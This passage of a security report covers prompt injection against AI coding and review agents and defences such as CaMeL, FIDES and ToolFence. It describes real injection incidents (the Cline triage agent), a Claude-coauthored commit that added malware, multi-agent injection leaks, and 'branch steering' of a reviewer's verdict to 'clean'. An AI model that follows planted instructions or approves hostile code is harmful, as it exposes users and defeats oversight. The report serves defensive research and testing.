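In other cases, the attack went through the model. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports an April 2026 disclosure that researchers had hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

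Real attackers seem to have done this too. Cline, an AI coding tool, used a Claude-based agent to sort incoming bug reports. According to the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry, an unknown person reportedly used prompt injection against that agent as one step towards getting Cline's publishing credentials. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm. It remained the current version for about eight hours and also installed an unrelated program on users' computers. According to Cline's advisory, which OSV (2026) reproduces, the extra program was harmless and nothing else had changed. Cline has revoked the token and now publishes through a build service that authenticates itself to npm.

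The agent's only job was to sort bug reports, and few people would have thought of it as part of the release process. To know what an attacker could do by taking control of its agents, a team has to look at which credentials the agents can reach, directly or indirectly, rather than at the tasks it assigned them.

### A harmful dependency without an injection

An agent can also bring in malware when nobody has tried to give it instructions. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to a North Korean group. The attackers published bait packages that had working functions for cryptocurrency software and documentation praising the packages. The bait contained no malware, but it depended on a second package that stole secrets. When npm removed the second package, the attackers republished its code under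 a new name and kept the bait, along with whatever reputation it had built up.

On 28 February 2026, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus brought this malware into a cryptocurrency trading agent and put its users' wallets at risk. ReversingLabs counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months.

Pezo suggests that the packages were better at fooling AI agents than people. The evidence for this is thin, mainly two projects that involved an AI agent, and "co-authored" doesn't show whether Claude or the human developer picked the package. But the case does show a limit of defences against prompt injection. The documentation advertised a function that the project needed, so an agent that chose the package was doing what its user wanted.

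A reviewer who read only the newly added package would have found nothing wrong, because the malware was in one of that package's dependencies. Later versions hid it in compiled files, which language models can't easily read. If somebody had to approve each new dependency separately, including the indirect ones, the malicious package would at least have gotten a second look. If the coding agent works in an environment without wallet keys, malware that runs there can't steal them.

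### Limiting what the reviewer can reach

A project can limit the damage from an attack without relying on the model to recognise it. Each review can run in a fresh environment that contains no secrets and is deleted afterwards, so code from one package can't interfere with the next review. Unlike the sandboxes described earlier, which were used to observe a package, this one protects the reviewer's own systems, so it has to contain every tool that touches the author's files. CodeRabbit had a sandbox but ran one tool outside it, which was enough to expose the company's keys.

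The reviewer still needs a key to use a commercial language model. A separate program can hold that key outside the environment and forward requests to the model, so that code inside never has access to it.

A reviewer's access to the project can be read-only. The example configuration for Anthropic's *claude-code-security-review* lets the reviewer read code and comment on pull requests but not change files. If CodeRabbit's app had been limited in the same way, the stolen key would still have exposed private code, but nobody could have used it to plant malware.

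Anthropic also warns that this tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It advises projects to have a maintainer approve outside contributors' pull requests before the workflow runs. The warning is sensible, but following it rules out automatic review of the pull requests most likely to be hostile. The tool remains useful for catching colleagues' honest mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* adds that such reviews should complement rather than replace manual ones.

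A fixed answer format limits what the model can pass on. In a tutorial from freeCodeCamp, a program removes secrets from the code before the model reads it, asks for an answer in a strict structure, and treats an answer that doesn't fit as a failed review. If the structure allows only a verdict from a short list, a file name and a line number, there is almost no room for a command or a stolen password. A free-text explanation could contain either, so the system should show it only to people and never feed it to another program as instructions.

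Finally, the agent doesn't need the power to approve anything. A small separate program can read the verdict, check that it refers to the exact version under review, and then allow or block the change. Even an agent that an attacker fully controls can then submit only a verdict on the change it was given.

### Separating the planner from the reader

These limits suit a reviewer with one fixed task. An agent that has to choose its own steps is harder to confine, because it seems to need both the tools and the untrusted text. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models.

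*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with an agent that summarises meeting notes and sends the summary to an employee. A privileged model sees only the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. The privileged model can therefore have the summary sent without seeing its contents.

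CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns this idea into a system with enforceable rules:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.
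4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks those records against security policies and blocks the call if it breaks one.

The user's request, the tool descriptions and the interpreter are trusted, and anything from outside is untrusted. An injection that reaches the quarantined model can't send instructions back to the planner. It can only alter the value of a variable, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) puts it, and that value keeps an "untrusted" mark. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address stays marked wherever the program uses it.

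The marks matter because separating the models isn't enough to protect private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent with two models and no marks. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan was already going to send. With marks, the interpreter can refuse to send that reply. The refusal can still leak information if an outsider sees what the blocked message contained, but in that example it is harmless to show only which tool was blocked. An open-source project with public build logs would need to be careful about what those logs show.

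### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take a related approach at Microsoft. Information-flow control is an older security technique that attaches labels to data and tracks them as programs combine and pass on the data. Their system, FIDES, uses one label for integrity (whether the source is trusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read the data). When an agent combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

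- integrity: trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted
- readers of the result = readers of *x* ∩ readers of *y*

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

A policy program checks the labels before each tool call. It can block any action with real consequences if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. It can also block a message if any recipient isn't allowed to read the contents.

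Under the first rule, everything an ordinary agent decides after reading one untrusted file counts as untrusted, so the policy blocks most of its useful actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass along without seeing. If the planner needs information to choose its next step, a quarantined model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The policy can let the planner see that answer because a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

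This doesn't stop every leak. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer a little about the private data that guided its choices. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because a rule strict enough to prevent it would block too much ordinary work.

### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested their system with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The completion rates below are averages of their results across the four environments, with no attack under way.

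| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the attacks, and FIDES recovered some of the usefulness that the ordinary agent lost under them. But the drop from 84% to 50% is hard to call "modest", as the paper does. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES came within 6.3 points of an ordinary agent, but the policies were switched off in that comparison, so it doesn't reflect the tasks they would have blocked.

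The zeros also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES with policies, but the researchers rejected them after checking by hand. Across all the agents they tested, the rejected cases included attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of harmful actions, but an attacker trying to deceive a code reviewer may only want to change its text from "malicious" to "clean".

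Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects the completion rate of newer models on a benchmark in which several agents work together on professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write a program for handling each tool's output before it has seen any, which stronger models do better. The researchers ran CaMeL without its optional policies on data, which would probably have blocked some further tasks.

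Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) report a much smaller penalty in *ToolFence*. Their system leaves the ordinary agent in place. A model that sees only the user's request and the trusted tool descriptions lists which tools the agent may use, where each piece of information may come from and how often the agent may act. A fixed program then checks every call against that list. If the user asks the agent to pay the company named in a bill, the program can block a payment to an account number that came from somewhere else, even though payments are allowed.

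With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0% and lowered task completion by two points. On the timed tasks, an agent with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as one with no defence, while an agent with CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

In exchange for that saving, part of the protection again depends on a model's judgement. When the agent proposes an action the list doesn't cover, another model can approve it, but the proposal comes from an agent that has read the attacker's text. CaMeL has no such step, and text that its planner never sees can't cause the planner to add actions. ToolFence's 0% applies to the attacks in the benchmark, and the rate could be higher against an attacker who wrote proposals to get that second model's approval.

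### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the instructions, including the planted text, as a trusted request, so the agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

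The researchers prove that any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data can fail in this way if the agents are flexible enough to pass on each other's results. To prevent this, they give each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

| Protection | Successful attacks, average of five models |
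|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction. Separate channels lowered task completion on the professional-task benchmark by a further 3.2 points on average. The benchmark's attacks aren't very strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the main support for the design is the argument for why it works, not the final 0.0%.

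A code-review system could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one agent reviews a pull request and writes a report, and a second agent, which can merge changes, receives the report as its instructions. If the report quotes a comment from the code, those instructions now include text written by the pull request's author. The second agent should instead receive the verdict as data.

### One package audit

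Suppose a company wants to audit a new version of a date-formatting library before its developers can install it. Every audit follows the same steps, so a programmer can write the plan once, and the company doesn't need a planning model. This avoids much of the loss of usefulness seen in the CaMeL tests, where models had to write a new plan for each task.

1. The company's update tool names the package and the version. This request is trusted.
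2. A fixed program downloads the package into a fresh environment without secrets and labels every file untrusted.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the files. For each one, it answers "malicious", "clean" or "no verdict" and may add a line number. The answers inherit the untrusted label.
4. A second disposable environment runs the package and records its behaviour. The record is also untrusted, since the author decided what the code would do there.
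5. A separate gate program checks that every file has a valid answer, combines the results and decides whether to hold the version. Only this program can add a package to the company's approved list, and it takes the name and version from the original request.

The table shows what happens if text in the package tries to misuse the reviewer.

| Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the company's keys to an outside server | The environment has no keys, and the model has no tools |
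| Run a command on the company's systems | The plan has no such step |
| Get a different package approved | The gate ignores any name the model supplies |
| Get this package declared clean | The model may answer "clean", and the gate receives a valid answer |

The first three protections work even if the attacker's text completely deceives the model. They depend on the sandbox being secure and the gate program having no flaws. It is more reasonable to assume that a small program that never changes has no flaws than to assume the same of a language model.

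### Why the verdict is still open to attack

The design can't do the same for the last row. Every verdict depends on the package's contents and is therefore untrusted, so if the gate required a trusted verdict, no package would pass. If the gate accepts an untrusted verdict, the package's author can influence the decision.

Shortening the answer doesn't help either. A choice between three verdicts carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. That is far too little for an instruction, but the attacker only needs to change "malicious" to "clean". FIDES can safely show its planner a yes or no answer about whether an email mentions a meeting, because a wrong answer does limited harm. In a security review, a wrong answer can mean accepting malicious code.

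CaMeL's guarantee allows this outcome, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, but can't add a new one. The audit's plan has one branch that holds the package and another that lets it through. An attacker who steers the program into the second branch gets malware approved without breaking the guarantee.

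Costa and colleagues mention a milder version of the problem, in which someone uses an email to tell the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. They suggest that a stricter policy could require trusted content as well as a trusted decision to send it. An email assistant could sometimes work under that policy, but a package reviewer couldn't, because its job is to judge files that strangers wrote.

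Labels also record who supplied a piece of text, not whether it is true. A function that steals passwords and a comment that describes it as routine come from the same author and carry the same label, so the label gives the model no reason to rely on the code over the comment. Comments can be identified by their syntax and stripped, but names and strings remain and can also mislead.

The gate can, however, hold a package on a "malicious" verdict alone, since a false alarm only causes a delay and takes some of a reviewer's time. A package with a "clean" verdict would still go through every other check, so an attacker who fooled the model would be no better off than if the company had no AI reviewer.

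## Combining AI review with other evidence

If an AI reviewer's "clean" verdict is one check among several, the others should fail for different reasons. Comments and documentation can mislead a language model, but they don't change what a package does in a sandbox, which account published it, which build service produced it or how long it has been public. An attacker can get around each of these checks too, but only by other means.

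Malware can stay idle in a sandbox, and fixed rules detect an attack only by signs that somebody has anticipated, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out. An attack may also leave few signs, as it did in XZ Utils, a compression library that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in the library's test files and altered the build scripts to extract it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). A scanner that searched only the ordinary source code would have had little to find.

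### Publisher history

pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, has an optional rule that compares each new version's publishing records with those of earlier versions. If earlier versions came from the project's build service and the new one didn't, pnpm refuses to install it. This can expose a thief who has stolen a maintainer's password and uploads malware by hand.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 reconstructed incidents involving stolen credentials, and the rule flagged 17. The other 24 belonged to packages whose earlier versions had no such records, so pnpm had nothing to compare them with. Attackers could have avoided 15 of the 17 flags by adding the missing records with the access they already had.

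The rule also blocks legitimate software. It stopped 16 of npm's 1,000 most downloaded packages from installing. Fourteen of those failures came from one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Among recently updated packages, the rule blocked 76 of 997.

Sometimes the records can't distinguish an attacker from a maintainer. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published version 0.30.4. The records for that version and the maintainers' own 0.30.3 named the same account, and neither version had a signed build record. A good publisher history belongs to the account, so an attacker who steals the account gets the history too.

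### Valid records for a malicious build

Provenance is a signed record of the repository and build process that produced a package. It makes a package harder to forge, but a build service will sign whatever it builds, including malicious code.

On 28 August 2026, an outsider got the release process of the npm package @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen to publish ten malicious versions. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. The project's own process did the publishing, so the attacker didn't need a maintainer's npm password or a long-lived key, as Sharma (2026) explains in *openapi-react-query-codegen compromised through an exposed npm publishing workflow*. According to JFrog's *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*, the provenance shows only that the job ran in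 that repository, "not that the job was clean".

Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) describes an earlier case, a worm that spread with valid provenance in May. Such cases are still unusual. Santos-Grueiro counted 4,229 malicious versions in npm security advisories and found that 119 of them, about 3%, went out through the project's own trusted publisher.

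Valid provenance can also name the wrong party. npm used to identify a trusted repository by its name alone, so if a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish the package. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that GitHub has shipped fixes and that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. npm now ties permission to publish to a repository's permanent identity after the first successful release. GitHub did not say in its statement whether this covers projects that had published before the change.

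A gate should therefore hold a package whose expected provenance is missing, but it shouldn't skip any other check because the provenance is valid.

### What a waiting period would have stopped

Waiting before installing a new version gives other people time to find malware in it. The malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The table shows how many of them each measure would have kept out. The last row combines the study's results for the two measures.

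| Measure | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---|
| pnpm's rule on publishing records | 17 |
| One-day wait | 36 |
| Seven-day wait | 40 |
| One-day wait and pnpm's rule | 41 |

All the known removal times were two and a half days or less, so Dependabot's three-day default would have worked as well as a seven-day wait. The perfect score in the last row is less certain because it depends on five releases that were still available after the one-day wait, and the study had to infer that they lacked provenance.

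*package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an earlier, less favourable count by William Woodruff, who found that eight of the ten supply chain attacks he examined had a window of under a week.

Both counts probably make waiting look more effective than it is, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and documented. Less noticeable malware can last for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. *CHASE* mentions a PyPI package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 until November 2024. The XZ backdoor was public for about five weeks, according to the timeline in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), so a seven-day wait would not have stopped it.

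The blogger insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, objects that waiting delays bug fixes and security patches, and doubts that it works. Santos-Grueiro's figures show that it does work against attacks that use stolen credentials. The objection about delay is stronger, although Dependabot exempts security fixes from its wait. Waiting doesn't help with accidental vulnerabilities, which can go unnoticed for far longer than any reasonable delay.

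If everyone waited to adopt new releases and nobody examined them in the meantime, malware would only be found later. Scanners and security researchers can examine a release without using it, but some malware may be detectable only in use. The XZ backdoor, for example, caused errors in a memory-checking tool before anyone identified it. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) suggests that a few core projects could help by reviewing their own updates promptly. Waiting also leaves time for AI reviews that are too slow for npm's five-minute scan.

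Few projects had set a waiting period for dependency updates before GitHub made one the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set one by April 2026, most often seven days. The study didn't measure whether waiting had prevented any attacks. Projects should also check that their tool enforces the wait, because some tools allow exceptions. For example, pnpm's default one-day wait lets a newer version through when no older one fits the request.

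### Two reviewers that miss the same things

Adding a second AI reviewer seems like an easy way to catch more malware. How much it helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same packages:

joint miss rate = first reviewer's miss rate × share of those misses that the second also misses

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of malicious packages.

- If their errors are independent, they jointly miss 10% × 10% = 1%.
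- If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, they jointly miss 10% × 60% = 6%.

These figures assume that the gate blocks a package if either reviewer flags it, so false alarms increase too. Suppose again that npm receives 300 malicious and 29,700 harmless packages a day, and that each reviewer flags 1% of the harmless ones. In the last column, the false alarms also overlap by 60%.

| | One reviewer | Two, independent | Two, with 60% overlap |
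|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages missed | 30 | 3 | 18 |
| Harmless packages blocked | 297 | 591 | 416 |

The worst combination is two reviewers that miss the same malware but raise different false alarms. The registry would then block 294 more harmless packages a day to catch 12 more malicious ones.

AI reviewers often miss the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A model got credit only if it explained the right flaw. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst found 32.5%. All eight missed the same 23 flaws. If their errors had been independent, the chance of even one flaw escaping all eight would have been about 5%.

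Two models from the same company can be almost redundant. GPT-6 sol missed 63 flaws, and the older GPT-5.6 sol missed 59 of them, so adding it would have caught only four more. Combining models from different companies worked better. The strongest models from xAI, OpenAI, Z.ai and Anthropic together missed 24 flaws, compared with 58 for the best one alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed only about one.

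Changing the method may help more than adding another model. Claude Opus 5.5, running in a security-focused tool from Anthropic, found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed. However, this cost about ten times as much as usual, and each report listed more than a dozen findings.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested second opinions on 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

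Majority voting makes poor use of several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and it did no better than its best member. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of the human annotators had chosen, so they could never all be wrong. The task wasn't code review, but the overlap in the Yang study suggests that correlated errors are a problem there too.

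Reviewers' tendency to make the same errors may not go away as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. These studies also all used honest mistakes, whereas an attacker who can test against both reviewers will look for something that both miss.

### Whether people still need to review code

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on code review, and research at Microsoft found that it rarely catches deep bugs. Monperrus says people can't keep up now that AI writes much of the code, and will approve changes without really reading them. He proposes that several independent AI reviewers must all agree before a change is merged. People would still decide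 on high-risk changes, new designs and code where the law requires a named person to be responsible.

Monperrus is right that human review lets many flaws through. Developers had merged all 265 of the changes in the Yang study, and the best AI reviewers found about three-quarters of the flaws. This shows that AI review can add a great deal, but not that it beats human review, since the study included only flaws that had got past whatever review the projects did.

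Monperrus's case is much weaker for hostile code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) also reports the framing experiment described earlier, which suggests that one false claim could sway several AI reviewers at once. Monperrus concedes that models may share blind spots and that nobody has fully solved prompt injection. Yet his list of routine changes that AI could approve alone includes dependency updates, the usual way a malicious package reaches a project. He also wants people to step in when an agent is uncertain or flags a change as risky, but neither will happen if an attacker has convinced the agent that the change is safe.

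The XZ Utils attacker gained the power to release code without review, so the case does not show that human reviewers miss malicious code too. The attacker, using the name Jia Tan, began contributing to the project in 2021. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) recounts how another account pressed the sole maintainer to work faster. By December 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes alone. The backdoored version came out in February 2024 "without prior review by other maintainers", according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025).

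The case therefore reveals little about how well people review code, but it is good evidence against relying on a contributor's reputation. Jia Tan's record looked excellent, and *Wolves in the Repository* says it is still hard to tell such a record from that of an enthusiastic volunteer. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), several participants said they treat every commit as possibly malicious, whoever wrote it.

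Nobody knows whether an AI reviewer would have caught the XZ Utils backdoor. The reviewer would have needed to examine the test files and build scripts, and Jia Tan, as a maintainer, might have been able to switch it off or ignore it.

It makes sense to have AI review every change and to require a second person's approval for those that could do the most damage, such as new dependencies, releases, and changes to the build or publishing process. A fixed rule should select those changes so that an AI reviewer can't exempt one. People can be fooled too, but an attacker can't privately test a deception on a particular maintainer hundreds of times, as they could with an AI reviewer.

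### Testing a reviewer before relying on it

A buyer or maintainer should start by testing the reviewer on samples it hasn't seen, preferably malware and vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training data ends. The number of samples also matters, because a reviewer that misses 10% of malware has a 4% chance of catching everything in a test of 30 malicious packages.

The test also needs plenty of harmless code of the kind the reviewer will see, including small, obscure packages if it will screen a registry. Even if the reviewer raised no false alarms on 300 harmless packages, that would be only fairly good evidence that its false positive rate is below 1%, and GitHub considers 1% too high for npm.

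Somebody should check the AI's explanations as well as its verdicts. In 68% of the misses in the Yang study, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. A test that checked only the location would have counted these as successes.

Running a reviewer several times on the same code shows whether its misses are consistent or random. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of malicious packages. The first always misses the same 10%, while the second has a 10% chance of missing each package on each run. Running the second reviewer twice would cut its misses to 1%, but running the first twice wouldn't reduce its misses at all. An attacker could test malware privately against the first reviewer until something got through, then submit it knowing it would pass again. Testing in advance wouldn't help against the second reviewer, but an attacker who submitted the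 same malware ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Yang and colleagues ran each model only once per change, so their results can't show whether the models' misses are consistent or random.

Refusals, crashes and empty reports should count as misses. The Yang study, in which GPT-5.6 sol reviewed the same changes with and without OpenAI's Codex Security plugin, shows how much this can matter.

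| | Without the plugin | With the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, of 265 | 148 | 126 |
| Empty reports | 41 | 72 |
| Recall, leaving out empty reports | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| Recall, counting them as misses | 55.8% | 47.5% |

A vendor that left out the empty reports could claim that the plugin made almost no difference.

A team that already has other checks should measure what a new AI reviewer catches that those checks miss. It needs to count the cases that get past all the checks, including the new reviewer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that knowing how strongly each pair of models is correlated isn't enough to work out how often all of them fail at once.

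Testers should attack the system as the team will use it, with the owner's permission and in an isolated copy. The copy should have the same model, settings, filters and gate, since changing any of them can change the result. The testers should know how the defences work and be free to revise their attempts after each failure. They should report how many attempts they made, because five failed attacks are little evidence that the system is secure. The team should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, even if the product keeps the same name.
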